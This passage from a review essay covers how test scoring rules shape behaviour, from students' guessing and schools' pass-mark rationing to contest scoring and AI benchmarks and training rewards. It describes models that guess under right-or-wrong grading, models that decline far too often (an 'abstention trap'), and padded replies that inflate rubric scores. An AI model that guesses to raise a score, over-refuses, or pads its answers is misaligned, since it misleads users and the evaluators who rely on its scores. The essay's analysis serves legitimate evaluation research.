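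Espinosa and Gardeazabal, in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, show that the equivalence holds only for risk-neutral students, who care only about their average score. Suppose a student has one mark from the rest of the test and values a total score at its square root, so each extra mark matters less than the one before. This student should answer only when their confidence is above 0.31 if an error loses a third of a mark, or above 0.28 if an omission earns a quarter. The penalty makes answering riskier because it widens the gap between a right answer and an error from 1 mark to 1.33.

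They also show that an examiner can adjust the rules to make them equivalent for risk-averse students too. One way is to start every student at minus a third of a mark per question, then give 4/3 for a right answer, 1/3 for an omission and 0 for an error. Every set of answers then earns the same total as it would under the penalty, so a student who cares only about the total has no reason to answer differently.

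Espinosa and Gardeazabal tested the theory in a field experiment on students sitting multiple-choice exams. The number of omissions depended on the scoring rule, knowledge and gender, and they attribute the differences between rules to risk aversion. In a VoxEU column, Akyol, Key and Krishna cite the pair's later paper, *Do students behave rationally in multiple-choice tests?* (2013), as experimental evidence that the two kinds of rule can be made equivalent. The findings are compatible because the first concerns the usual versions of the rules, while the second can hold once an examiner has matched them.

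Students may respond differently to two scoring rules that produce the same totals if the rules are described differently. In three experiments with hypothetical tests, *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* found that how certain people thought they needed to be before answering depended on how the instructions framed the scores. Prospect theory predicts this because, in the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as final totals.

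### How much caution costs

*Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior* (Budescu and Bo, 2015) combines prospect theory with item response theory, a standard way to estimate a student's chance of getting a question right. In the model, any penalty for wrong answers hurts students who know the scoring rule, especially those who are averse to risk or to losses. Heavier penalties also make the scores more biased and more variable as estimates of ability.

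A simple version shows how. If a student feels a loss λ times as strongly as an equal gain, answering seems worthwhile when

p > λ / (λ + k − 1)

With four options and a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2, the confidence a student needs before answering rises from 0.25 to 0.40. A student who is 35% sure of an answer therefore omits the question, giving up the 0.13 marks that an equally knowledgeable student without loss aversion would gain on average by answering.

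Real students may be less cautious than that. Akyol and colleagues used answers to the Turkish university entrance exam to estimate how sure students had to be before they answered a question. Each question has five options, and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark. High-ability men skipped a question unless they were about 26% sure, and high-ability women unless they were about 27% sure, compared with 20% for a risk-neutral student. In the simple formula, the men's and women's thresholds correspond to λ of about 1.4 and 1.5. Stronger students, who had more to lose from a few marks, were more cautious.

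Simulations by Akyol and colleagues also favour penalties. Raising the deduction from 0.25 to 1 identified the most able students about as well as lengthening the test from 45 to 70 questions. Budescu and Bo measure errors in the estimated scores rather than the ability of the students who come top, which is why their findings seem to contradict this. The result also depends on students' risk aversion, which was slight in the Turkish data.

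### Differences between women and men

Researchers have studied gender in particular because a test that rewards risk-taking could disadvantage women if they are more risk-averse on average. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 maths tests. Errors always scored 0, but omissions scored 0 on half of the questions and 1 on the other half. Female participants omitted more questions than male participants when omissions earned credit, and risk aversion was the main explanation.

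Hartford and Spearman (2014), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, used a natural experiment in South Africa, where a department stopped deducting marks for errors. The deductions had disadvantaged women, and the effect was largest among those with high scores. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2020), in *The Gender-bias Effect of Test Scoring and Framing*, also found that the gender gap was concentrated among high scorers. Under formula scoring, women omitted more questions, got fewer right and earned lower grades on average, but the differences depended strongly on how the instructions presented the rule.

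In contrast to some other experiments, *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* found that the penalties on a microeconomics exam did not harm women. More than 500 students at a Spanish university took the exam, and the questions that carried a penalty were chosen at random for each student.

Preparation may reduce the gender gap in skipped questions. *Gender Gap and Multiple Choice Exams in Public Selection Processes* examined the 2019 exam for medical residents in Spain, for which candidates train intensively. Women still skipped more questions than men, but the difference was smaller than in earlier research. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, by Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, studied a professional exam before and after it reduced the number of options per question. With fewer options, a blind guess broke even on average instead of losing marks. Women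 answered fewer questions than men, but the size of the difference varied among candidates.

The evidence that men and women omit questions at different rates is stronger than the evidence that their results differ greatly. The small number of marks at stake helps explain why. On a five-option test, omitting a question with a 30% chance of success loses an expected 0.125 marks, so ten such omissions lose 1.25. In the Turkish exam, men and women behave differently only on questions where their best option has a 26% to 27% chance of being correct. Akyol and colleagues found that changing the penalty hardly altered the share of men among the top scorers.

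### Credit for narrowing down the options

A student who rules out two of four options but omits the question gets the same zero as one who knows nothing about it. Several scoring rules give credit for this partial knowledge by letting students mark more than one option.

The subset rule in *An axiomatization of multiple choice test scoring* (2015) lets a student choose any number of options. A student whose choices include the right option earns the full mark divided by the number chosen, so choosing two earns half the mark. A student whose choices don't include it earns nothing.

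Elimination marking asks students to strike out the options they believe are wrong. De Laet, Vanderoost and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams*, used a version for four-option questions that gives 1 mark for striking out all three wrong options, 1/3 for two, 1/9 for one, and 0 for a blank. A student who strikes out the right answer loses 1/3 of a mark, however many options they remove. Eliminating options at random has an expected score of zero. For example, a student who strikes out two options at random is equally likely to gain or lose 1/3 of a mark.

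*More "Oust The Incorrect"*, a note on an earlier elimination scheme, looks at a rule with no deductions. It gives one point for each wrong option struck out and zero for the whole question if the student strikes out the right one. On a question with four options, a student who knows nothing can expect 0.75 points from striking out one or three at random, and 1 point, a third of the maximum, from striking out two.

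Suppose a student assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05 to the four options. The table shows the expected score under each rule for keeping the most likely options. The maximum score is 1.

| Options kept | Subset rule | Elimination marking | One point per option struck out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Three | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| All four | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

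The subset rule and this version of elimination marking create the same incentives, because the elimination score always equals 4/3 times the subset score, minus 1/3. Mortier and colleagues' result for lists of answers applies to both, so a single answer is always among the best choices. The scheme with one point per option awards two-thirds for keeping two options, more than the subset rule's half, which makes hedging the best strategy for this student.

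Elimination marking still helps a cautious student. In this example, a student who commits to one option has a 50% chance of losing 1/3 of a mark. Keeping two options reduces that chance to 10% and lowers the expected mark by only 0.07. If losses count double, the expected value is 0.23 for keeping two options and 0.17 for committing to one.

De Laet and colleagues tried elimination marking in two exams for first-year engineering students in Leuven.

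| Exam | Students | Questions | Students who ever showed doubt | Answers showing doubt | Answers left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical networks | 437 | 26 | 79.4% | 10.7% | 19.7% |
| Philosophy | 454 | 30 | 96.7% | 22.0% | 4.9% |

In elimination marking, "doubt" means striking out one or two options. When philosophy students kept two options, the right answer was one of them about 81% of the time, so their doubts usually reflected partial knowledge. The average mark and pass rate were about the same as in previous years, but those years had different students and questions, so the comparison can't show precisely what the new rule changed. Women expressed doubt more often than men in the first exam and less often in the second, but overall scores didn't differ significantly by gender in either. Of 134 students who answered a questionnaire, 78% preferred elimination marking to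 ordinary penalties.

### Asking students how certain they are

In certainty-based marking, test takers give one answer and state how certain they are of it. Stating higher certainty earns them more marks if the answer is right and loses them more if it is wrong. Like confidence rewards for models, the scheme is meant to encourage honest reports of certainty.

Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, studied 334 first-year physiotherapy students who took six exams of this kind. The scale had several levels, and its upper boundaries were near 70%, 85% and 95%. The scores in this table are out of 20 and reproduce the expected values they report at the two highest boundaries. The last three columns show the expected score for a student whose true chance of being right is 80%, 90% or 97%.

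| Stated certainty | If right | If wrong | 80% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–85% | 18 | 0 | 14.4 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 85–95% | 19 | −6 | 14.0 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| Above 95% | 20 | −20 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

In each case, the honest level has the highest expected score, but the margin is small. A student who is 97% sure gains about half a mark on average by claiming the top level instead of the one below, but risks losing 20 marks instead of 6.

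Wu and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each student's chance of getting each question right, then compared it with the certainty the student stated. Students understated their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstated it when they were likely to be wrong. The researchers explain this with prospect theory, saying that students were averse to risk and losses when success was likely and sought risk when it was unlikely.

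Poor self-knowledge could produce the same pattern. A student who can't tell a 95% chance from a 75% chance will report something in between, which is too low for the easy question and too high for the hard one. The estimated chance of success comes from exam results, not from the student's beliefs at the time, so the study can't fully separate dishonest reports from honest mistakes. Either way, the reports were not reliably accurate, even though the rule rewards truthful reporting on average.

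### The length of the test

If a test is meant to measure ability, the best mark for an omission depends on the number of questions. Direr, in *How to score a multiple choice test?*, weighs two sources of error. Guesses add luck to the score, while omissions hide differences in students' partial knowledge.

Suppose two students are unsure of the same questions, but one student's best guess is right 40% of the time and the other's is right 25% of the time. If both omit these questions, their scores won't reflect this difference, however long the test is. If both answer ten of them, the better student leads by 1.5 right answers on average, but the lead varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. With 100 such questions, the average lead is 15 and the standard deviation is only about 6.5.

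Luck is the main problem on a short test, where Direr finds that the best mark for an omission is positive, so that unsure students leave questions blank. On a long test, luck averages out and the best mark is negative, so that everyone answers. In his simulations, number-right scoring, which encourages answering, is efficient only on tests with more than about 80 questions. Formula scoring and number-right scoring measure ability about equally well, and a test that uses either needs on average 30% more questions to match the accuracy of the best rule.

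### From students to trained models

The expected-score arithmetic applies to any test taker, but the usual exam penalty of a third of a mark has a different effect on open questions. With four options, the best answer always has a probability of at least 0.25, so the penalty gives a student or a model no reason to decline. A model asked for someone's date of birth may have no candidate above 0.01, so the same penalty gives it good reason to decline.

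For four-option questions, the reward Jha and colleagues tested with an abstention score of −0.5 is equivalent to formula scoring on a different scale. Neither of their models declined any medical questions after training with it, whereas students facing equivalent rules omit some questions. This difference fits the idea that training towards a high average reward produces no aversion to risk, although the models may also have declined very rarely before this training.

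The choice between penalising errors and rewarding omissions matters to risk-averse students but makes no difference under GRPO. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and one error, scores of 1, 0 and −1/3 give advantages of 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98. Scores of 1, 1/4 and 0 give the same advantages, because only the relative spacing of the scores matters.

Some trained models decline far too often, as a nervous student might, but probably for a different reason. In the abstention trap that Gao and colleagues describe, the model declines because its early groups contained few right answers for GRPO to reinforce. Explaining the rule more clearly, or allowing more practice under the same reward, might help a student but probably would not help the model.

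Unlike a student, a model in training may never see the scoring rule. If the prompt states the rule, the model's position is more like a student's, but it then has to follow an instruction, which is a different ability from having learned a habit through rewards.

For models as for test takers, a score that depends on willingness to guess does not measure knowledge alone. If two models know the same amount, but one declines a fifth of the questions and could have got 30% of those right, it scores six percentage points lower under number-right scoring. An examiner can remove this difference by making everyone answer, which Direr recommends on a long test. But a developer who used the same rule as a training reward, with a negative score for abstaining and zero for an error, would teach the model to guess.

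## Studies of schools and contests: pass marks and all-or-nothing scoring

When a government judges a school by the share of pupils who pass a test, teachers respond by choosing which pupils to help, much as an exam candidate responds to a scoring rule by choosing which questions to answer. Each pupil is like one yes-or-no criterion in a rubric, and a teacher with limited time has to decide which criteria to work on.

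### Where a pass mark directs effort

No Child Left Behind (NCLB), a US federal law of the early 2000s, made states judge schools by the share of pupils who reached a pass mark. In a newspaper commentary, *No Child's mandates failing some students* (2006), the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings gives an example with a pass mark of 70%. A school gets no credit for raising a pupil's score from 15 to 69, or from 70 to 95, but its pass rate rises if a pupil goes from 69 to 71.

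Teachers can't predict scores exactly, so the incentive falls gradually on either side of the pass mark. Suppose a pupil's score has a standard deviation of 8 marks, and extra teaching raises the expected score by 5 marks.

| Expected score without help | Chance of passing without help | Chance with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.4 points |
| 60 | 10.6% | 26.6% | 16.0 points |
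| 67 | 35.4% | 59.9% | 24.5 points |
| 75 | 73.4% | 89.4% | 16.0 points |
| 90 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.5 points |

If the school were judged by its average score, the same help would add 5 marks whichever of these pupils received it. If it is judged by its pass rate, it gains about ten times as much from helping the pupil at 67 as from helping the pupil at 50, and almost nothing from helping the pupil at 90. Theory therefore predicts that schools judged by pass rate will shift effort towards pupils near the pass mark, and away from those who will probably pass without help or fail even with it.

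It also predicts that who benefits depends on where the pass mark is set. Raising the mark to 80 increases the gain from helping the pupil at 75 from 16 to 23 points and reduces the gain from helping the pupil at 60 from 16 to 2.4.

### Chicago

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) tested these predictions in Chicago's public schools, which went through two such changes, the district's own accountability reforms in 1996 and NCLB in 2002. After both, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range. The weakest pupils did not score higher in either subject, and in the 2007 working paper Neal and Schanzenbach report only mixed evidence of gains among the strongest.

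A difference in scores before and after a reform can also reflect other changes in the schools. But there is no obvious reason why a general improvement in teaching would leave out the weakest pupils, and the same pattern appeared after two reforms six years apart.

A harder objection is that pupils in the middle may learn most from extra teaching, whatever the rule. Neal and Schanzenbach can partly answer this because the required standard differed between grades and years. From results for fifth and sixth graders, they conclude that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. However, they inferred that time from test scores rather than observing it.

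### Inside one school

Booher-Jennings studied teachers' practices directly in an urban elementary school in Texas. Her article *Below the bubble* (2005) describes how teachers diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they believed were close to passing the state test. They also favoured "accountable" pupils, whose results affected the school's rating.

In a third practice, teachers referred pupils for special education to try to remove those likely to lower the rating. If 60 of 100 pupils pass and the school can exclude ten who would fail, its pass rate rises from 60% to 67% without any pupil learning more. The simple theory of effort doesn't account for this response because it assumes a fixed list of pupils.

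According to the article, teachers went along with this because the district and the wider system equated good teaching with high test scores, which changed how teachers saw their profession and dealt with each other. So the practices came from this culture as well as the arithmetic of the pass rate, and a school with the same rule but a different culture might have behaved differently. Fieldwork in one school shows that this kind of rationing happens, but not how common it is.

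### Evidence for and against the pattern

The economist Randy Reback also studied Texas, using data on the distribution of pupils' achievement. According to Eduwonkette's summary, *Madame Secretary Demands Triage, Randy Reback Delivers* (2008), schools with an incentive to raise maths results directed maths resources at specific pupils, but also made broad changes that helped very low achievers. The targeted pupils' reading tended to suffer, so schools shifted effort between subjects as well as between pupils.

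*Which Students are Left Behind?* examines pupils from racial groups that were already doing well. Under NCLB, a school could face sanctions if too few pupils in any one of five racial groups passed, which gave it a reason to move resources away from these successful groups. In statewide maths results for third and fourth graders, pupils from successful groups gained less over the next year at schools likely to face sanctions than comparable pupils did at passing schools.

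Matthew Springer dissents most clearly, in Education Next's *Accountability Incentives*. Springer analysed three years of maths scores for 300,000 pupils in a western state that tested them every autumn and spring. Teachers could easily have picked out pupils near the pass mark, because within days of the autumn test they received a projection of each pupil's spring score. If they had concentrated on those pupils, gains would have peaked around the pass mark.

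Springer found no such peak. In schools that had missed their targets the year before, the lowest performers gained about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly twice as much as pupils expected to finish just below the mark. Pupils expected to pass also gained more than similar pupils in schools that had met their targets. This last result is hard to reconcile with *Which Students are Left Behind?*, although Springer sorts pupils by their own expected scores and that paper sorts them by the success of their racial group.

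Springer's method may hide part of the effect. To correct for the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average, Springer compared each pupil's gain with the gains of pupils across the state who had similar autumn scores. If every school had favoured pupils near the pass mark equally, the benchmark would have included that advantage and the comparison would have missed it. The analysis is therefore weaker evidence that no school rationed than that struggling schools rationed no more than others. Springer also cautions that the state was unusually white and rural, with small schools.

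The difficulty of the standard may explain some of the disagreement. *Measure for Measure*, a study of pupil-level data from a large urban district, found that educators under pressure focused on the pupils closest to proficiency, but whether lower or higher performers gained most depended on how hard the standard was. In Springer's state, 90% of fourth graders met the maths standard in 2005, so many weak pupils there could have been within reach of it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the pupils who gained most were expected to fall well short.

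### Several pass marks instead of one

With enough pass marks at different levels, almost every pupil is close to one. *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with such a scheme in 180 Tanzanian primary schools. In 60 of the schools, teachers earned a bonus for each skill that each pupil mastered, from recognising numbers to multiplication. The bonus was larger for skills that fewer pupils mastered, much as VeRPO gives more weight to tests that fewer programs pass.

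Another 60 schools used a tournament that paid teachers bonuses according to how their pupils ranked against others who had started at a similar level. In theory this gives teachers a reason to help every pupil, since any of them can move up. The last 60 schools paid no bonuses. Both bonus schemes had the same budget per pupil, and the average bonus was about half a month's pay.

The table shows the effect after two years, in standard deviations above the schools without bonuses.

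| Scheme | Tests that determined bonuses | Tests that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Several pass marks | 0.22 | 0.095 |
| Tournament | 0.13 | 0.041 |

The difference between the schemes could be due to chance on either test, and so could the tournament's effect on the tests without a bonus. Mbiti and colleagues think the effects were smaller on those tests because pupils tried less hard. In the second year, both schemes produced similar gains in all five bands of starting achievement, which is the important result for the theory of thresholds. In an earlier brief on the Tanzanian programme, Schipper, Mbiti and Romero (2022) also reported no systematic difference by starting score in any year.

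Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence about cause than the American studies. But none of its schools used a single pass mark, so it can't show that adding more pass marks prevented rationing. Mbiti and colleagues also point out that the predicted difference between the two schemes shrinks if teaching is more productive with stronger pupils. They did not find clear evidence of how teachers changed their work. Teacher absence did not fall, and the estimates suggesting more time spent teaching were too imprecise to rely on.

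### Questions with several parts

Some multiple-choice questions ask candidates to judge several statements or pick several options, so an answer can be partly right. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow and colleagues (2023) rescored German dental students' existing answers under 41 published rules. Several of these rules are credit curves like those discussed earlier. Students choose a stated number of correct options in "pick-N" questions and mark each statement true or false in "multiple true-false" questions. The table gives average scores out of 1.

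| Credit rule | Pick-N | Multiple true-false |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Fourth power of the share right | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Cube | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Square | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The answers are identical in every row. On true-false questions, students marked 86% of the statements correctly but got every statement in a question right only 51% of the time. The dental school's pass mark is 60% for every question type, so the average true-false score would fail under all-or-nothing scoring and pass under any of the other four rules.

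The choice of scoring method matters less if the aim is only to rank candidates. Part credit separates a candidate who makes one mistake from one who makes four, and some medical exams have been modestly more reliable with it than with all-or-nothing scoring. However, *A brief report on a comparison of six scoring methods* (1993) found too little evidence to prefer any of the six for ranking people, but warned that the method matters when examiners set a passing score.

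Rescoring old answers can't show how students would have behaved under a different rule. These exams also gave students little room to behave differently, because they couldn't skip a true-false statement or mark extra options in a pick-N question. If the statements are independent, the best strategy under every rule in the table is to choose the more likely answer for each.

The scoring rule could still affect where a student spends time. If a student knows the answers to four of a question's five statements and would guess the fifth at even odds, working out the fifth adds 0.1 to the expected score under linear credit and 0.5 under all-or-nothing scoring. If the student would have to guess all five, working out one adds 0.1 under linear credit but only 0.03 under all-or-nothing scoring. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a student short of time should finish the nearly complete questions first,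 for the same reason that a teacher judged by pass rates helps the pupil at 67. Testing this would require records of how long students spent on each statement under rules they knew in advance.

### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for teams of university students, gives no credit for partly correct programs. According to ICPC's *Judging Notes*, all problems have equal value and the team that solves the most wins. A program is rejected if it exceeds the time limit on even one test. Under the *ACM competition rules* that DVFU, a Russian university, uses for contests of this type, testing stops at the first failure.

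The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school pupils compete individually, divides each task into subtasks. IOI 2010 introduced subtasks of graduated difficulty, and a program earned a subtask's fixed points only if it passed all of that subtask's tests. IOI 2026's *Contest rules* keep this structure. A subtask's score is normally the lowest score on any of its tests, and the task's score is the sum of its subtask scores. MiMo's developers adapted this scheme, with conjunctive aggregation within subtasks and additive aggregation across them, as a training reward.

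The table applies the two systems to a task with subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points.

| What the program does | ICPC | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only the first subtask, then runs too slowly | Unsolved | 20 |
| Fails one test in the last subtask | Unsolved | 50 |
| Fails one test in every subtask | Unsolved | 0 |
| Passes every test | Solved | 100 |

Pass-rate reward would give the program in the third row nearly full marks.

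The two systems can also call for different choices. Suppose a contestant with an hour left can either write a slow program that is sure to earn 20 points under IOI scoring, or try for a complete solution that has a 15% chance of earning 100 points and otherwise earns nothing. Under IOI scoring the slow program is better, because the attempt at a complete solution earns only 15 points on average. Under ICPC scoring the slow program earns nothing, so the contestant should try for the complete solution.

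The ICPC and the IOI both give little or no penalty for failed attempts. The 2021 North America Championship of the ICPC added 20 minutes to a team's time for each wrong submission, but only on problems the team went on to solve, and time only broke ties. A team could therefore make a last-minute guess at an otherwise abandoned problem without penalty. The IOI keeps a contestant's best score for each subtask across all submissions. Kattis' *EGOI 2026 Kvaltävling*, the rules of a qualifying contest that uses IOI scoring, gives an example in which one submission earns 40 points, another earns the other 60, and the contestant gets all 100.

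A contestant can therefore secure the easy points first and then try for the hard ones without risking those already earned. But in most of the training experiments above, each attempt gets its own score, so a model that gives up a safe half-solution for a risky full one loses the partial credit if it fails. Partial credit may therefore discourage risky attempts less in an Olympiad than the same credit would in training.

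Advice to contestants fits the idea that the scoring rule affects behaviour. In the guide *IOI Strategy*, Mishra tells readers that subtasks change their strategy, how they write programs and how they should divide the 300 minutes of each contest day. But advice doesn't show what contestants actually do. Final scores don't either, because a zero can mean that someone failed at a problem or never tried it.

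Comparing submissions from the two contests would not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the organisers also choose problems to suit it. The IOI's scientific committee, in *ISC procedures and policies*, treats a shortage of possible subtasks as a strong reason to drop a proposed task. Each day, it also tries to include at least one task where every contestant can solve a subtask. Comparing Olympiad submissions from before and after 2010 would keep the type of contestant the same, but that year's new rules also changed the feedback contestants received while they worked.

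## Observation: scoring rules and behaviour in released models

Outsiders can read the scoring rules of the benchmarks used to test a released model, but they seldom know the reward its developer used in training. A benchmark's scoring rule can affect a model even if nobody trains on the benchmark. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, so the rule can favour a model that guesses.

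### Right-or-wrong benchmarks

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to decline a question. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to find out how common such grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code fixes real software bugs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge that rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as invented facts scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

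The survey shows which rules were in use, but not how much they changed any model. Ten benchmarks are also a small sample, and abstention hardly applies to some of them, such as the instruction-following benchmark IFEval.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a cause of false answers unrelated to scoring. Models' initial training to predict text produces errors even if the text contains none. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use their argument about benchmarks to explain why guessing persists after later training that could reduce it.

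### Stating the rule in the prompt

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule alongside each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested it on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The table compares two OpenAI models, with figures in percent.

| Model | Rule stated in the prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
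| o4-mini | Only right answers earn credit | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Only right answers earn credit | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When the prompt states no scoring rule, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A deduction of 0.09 marks per wrong answer would give GPT-5-mini the higher score. GPT-5-mini is more accurate when the prompt tells both models to guess, so its lower accuracy without a rule came from declining to answer more often, not from being less able to answer correctly.

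GPT-5-mini's decisions to decline were mostly sensible. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 6, so fewer than one in ten of the extra attempts succeeded.

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether stating the rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. With this method, a model answers each question twice and declines if the answers are inconsistent. They tried it on four models in February 2026. Each cell shows the score without the method, then with it. The last column is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

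| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Right minus wrong, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The method lowers every model's accuracy when no rule is stated, which gives a developer who competes on accuracy a reason to reject it. It improves every score when a rule is stated. But when the prompt tells the model to guess, the model picks the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the small gains in the middle column come from the second attempt rather than from abstention.

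The experiment also shows that these models respond to a stated rule. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. With a one-mark penalty for wrong answers, stating the penalty in the prompt raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22. All four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the method, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

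This result is more encouraging than Moon's with small open models, where raising the stated threshold did not increase abstention. The models differ in size and the prompts in wording, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

#### Objections to stated rules

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give a confidence threshold, so a benchmark with no stated rule is closer to ordinary use. Such a benchmark could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. They also note that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined provides no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1648", which may be the most useful reply.

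Budescu and Bar-Hillel preferred to score exams by counting right answers without penalizing wrong ones, partly because people misjudge their own uncertainty. A model's score under a stated penalty likewise depends on what it knows, how well it estimates its chance of being right, and whether it follows the instruction. Testing one model under several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues did, helps to separate these abilities, which a single leaderboard score can't do.

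### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Some evaluations now deduct marks for errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing and safety, which uses a net score of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, also uses a net score, which ranges from −100 to 100. Declining to answer scores 0, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% sure.

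Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 33. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The benchmark's latest version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the comparison understates the improvement.

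The most accurate model often does not have the highest net score. In April, GPT-5.5 came first on accuracy with 57% but third on net score with 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. The November results show the same pattern. Gemini 4 Carbon's breakdown below is calculated from its net score and its published hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all its responses that were not correct.

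| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. They would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.54. The last column applies the larger penalty to the same answers, but a model told about that penalty might decline more questions.

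A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a high net score either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which is not among the top three on net score.

The rise in net scores can't show that developers changed their rewards. Newer models may know more, decline to answer more often, or both. Training with a three-way reward would produce more abstention, as it did in controlled experiments. But fine-tuning on examples of models declining to answer could also do this, as could choosing among finished models by net score.

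### The same work under different benchmarks

Benchmarks for longer tasks use several of the credit curves that developers use in training. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects. Its scoring is all-or-nothing, since a project counts only if the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, adds a gate, so a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it passes every criterion.

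AutomationBench-AA gives credit by sub-task. Its tasks take place in simulated business software, and the score is the share of a task's objectives the agent completes without violating a guardrail. HealthBench uses a weighted rubric. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a model judges replies against 48,562 criteria in total, covering qualities such as accuracy and communication.

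OpenAI has changed how it reports HealthBench because long replies have more chances to satisfy criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a correction that the company estimated by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity:

adjusted score = score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

The length correction leaves the score of a 2,000-character reply unchanged, subtracts points from longer replies and adds points to shorter ones. It changed the ranking of OpenAI's own models.

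| Model | Average length | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first to last. Models trained on weighted-sum rubrics also wrote much longer answers, but GPT-5.1's long answers are weak evidence that it was trained with such a reward, since a developer can make a model wordier in many ways.

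The correction penalizes length regardless of content. Cutting 500 characters raises the adjusted score if they earned less than 2.99 points, even if they contained a useful warning that no criterion mentions. The penalty varies between versions of the benchmark, from 3.92 points on the hard version and 1.47 on the one for clinicians to only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, where length has little effect on the score.

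The table compares three scoring rules on four invented replies to a written task with ten equally weighted requirements. The first rule gives the share of requirements met, the second applies HealthBench's length correction to that share, and the third gives credit only if a reply meets every requirement and contains no material hallucinations.

| Reply | Share met | Share met, adjusted for length | All-or-nothing |
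|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 8, in 2,000 characters | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Meets 9, in 4,000 characters | 90 | 78 | 0 |
| Meets 10, in 4,000 characters, with an invented fact | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| Meets 10, in 4,000 characters, with no invented facts | 100 | 88 | 100 |

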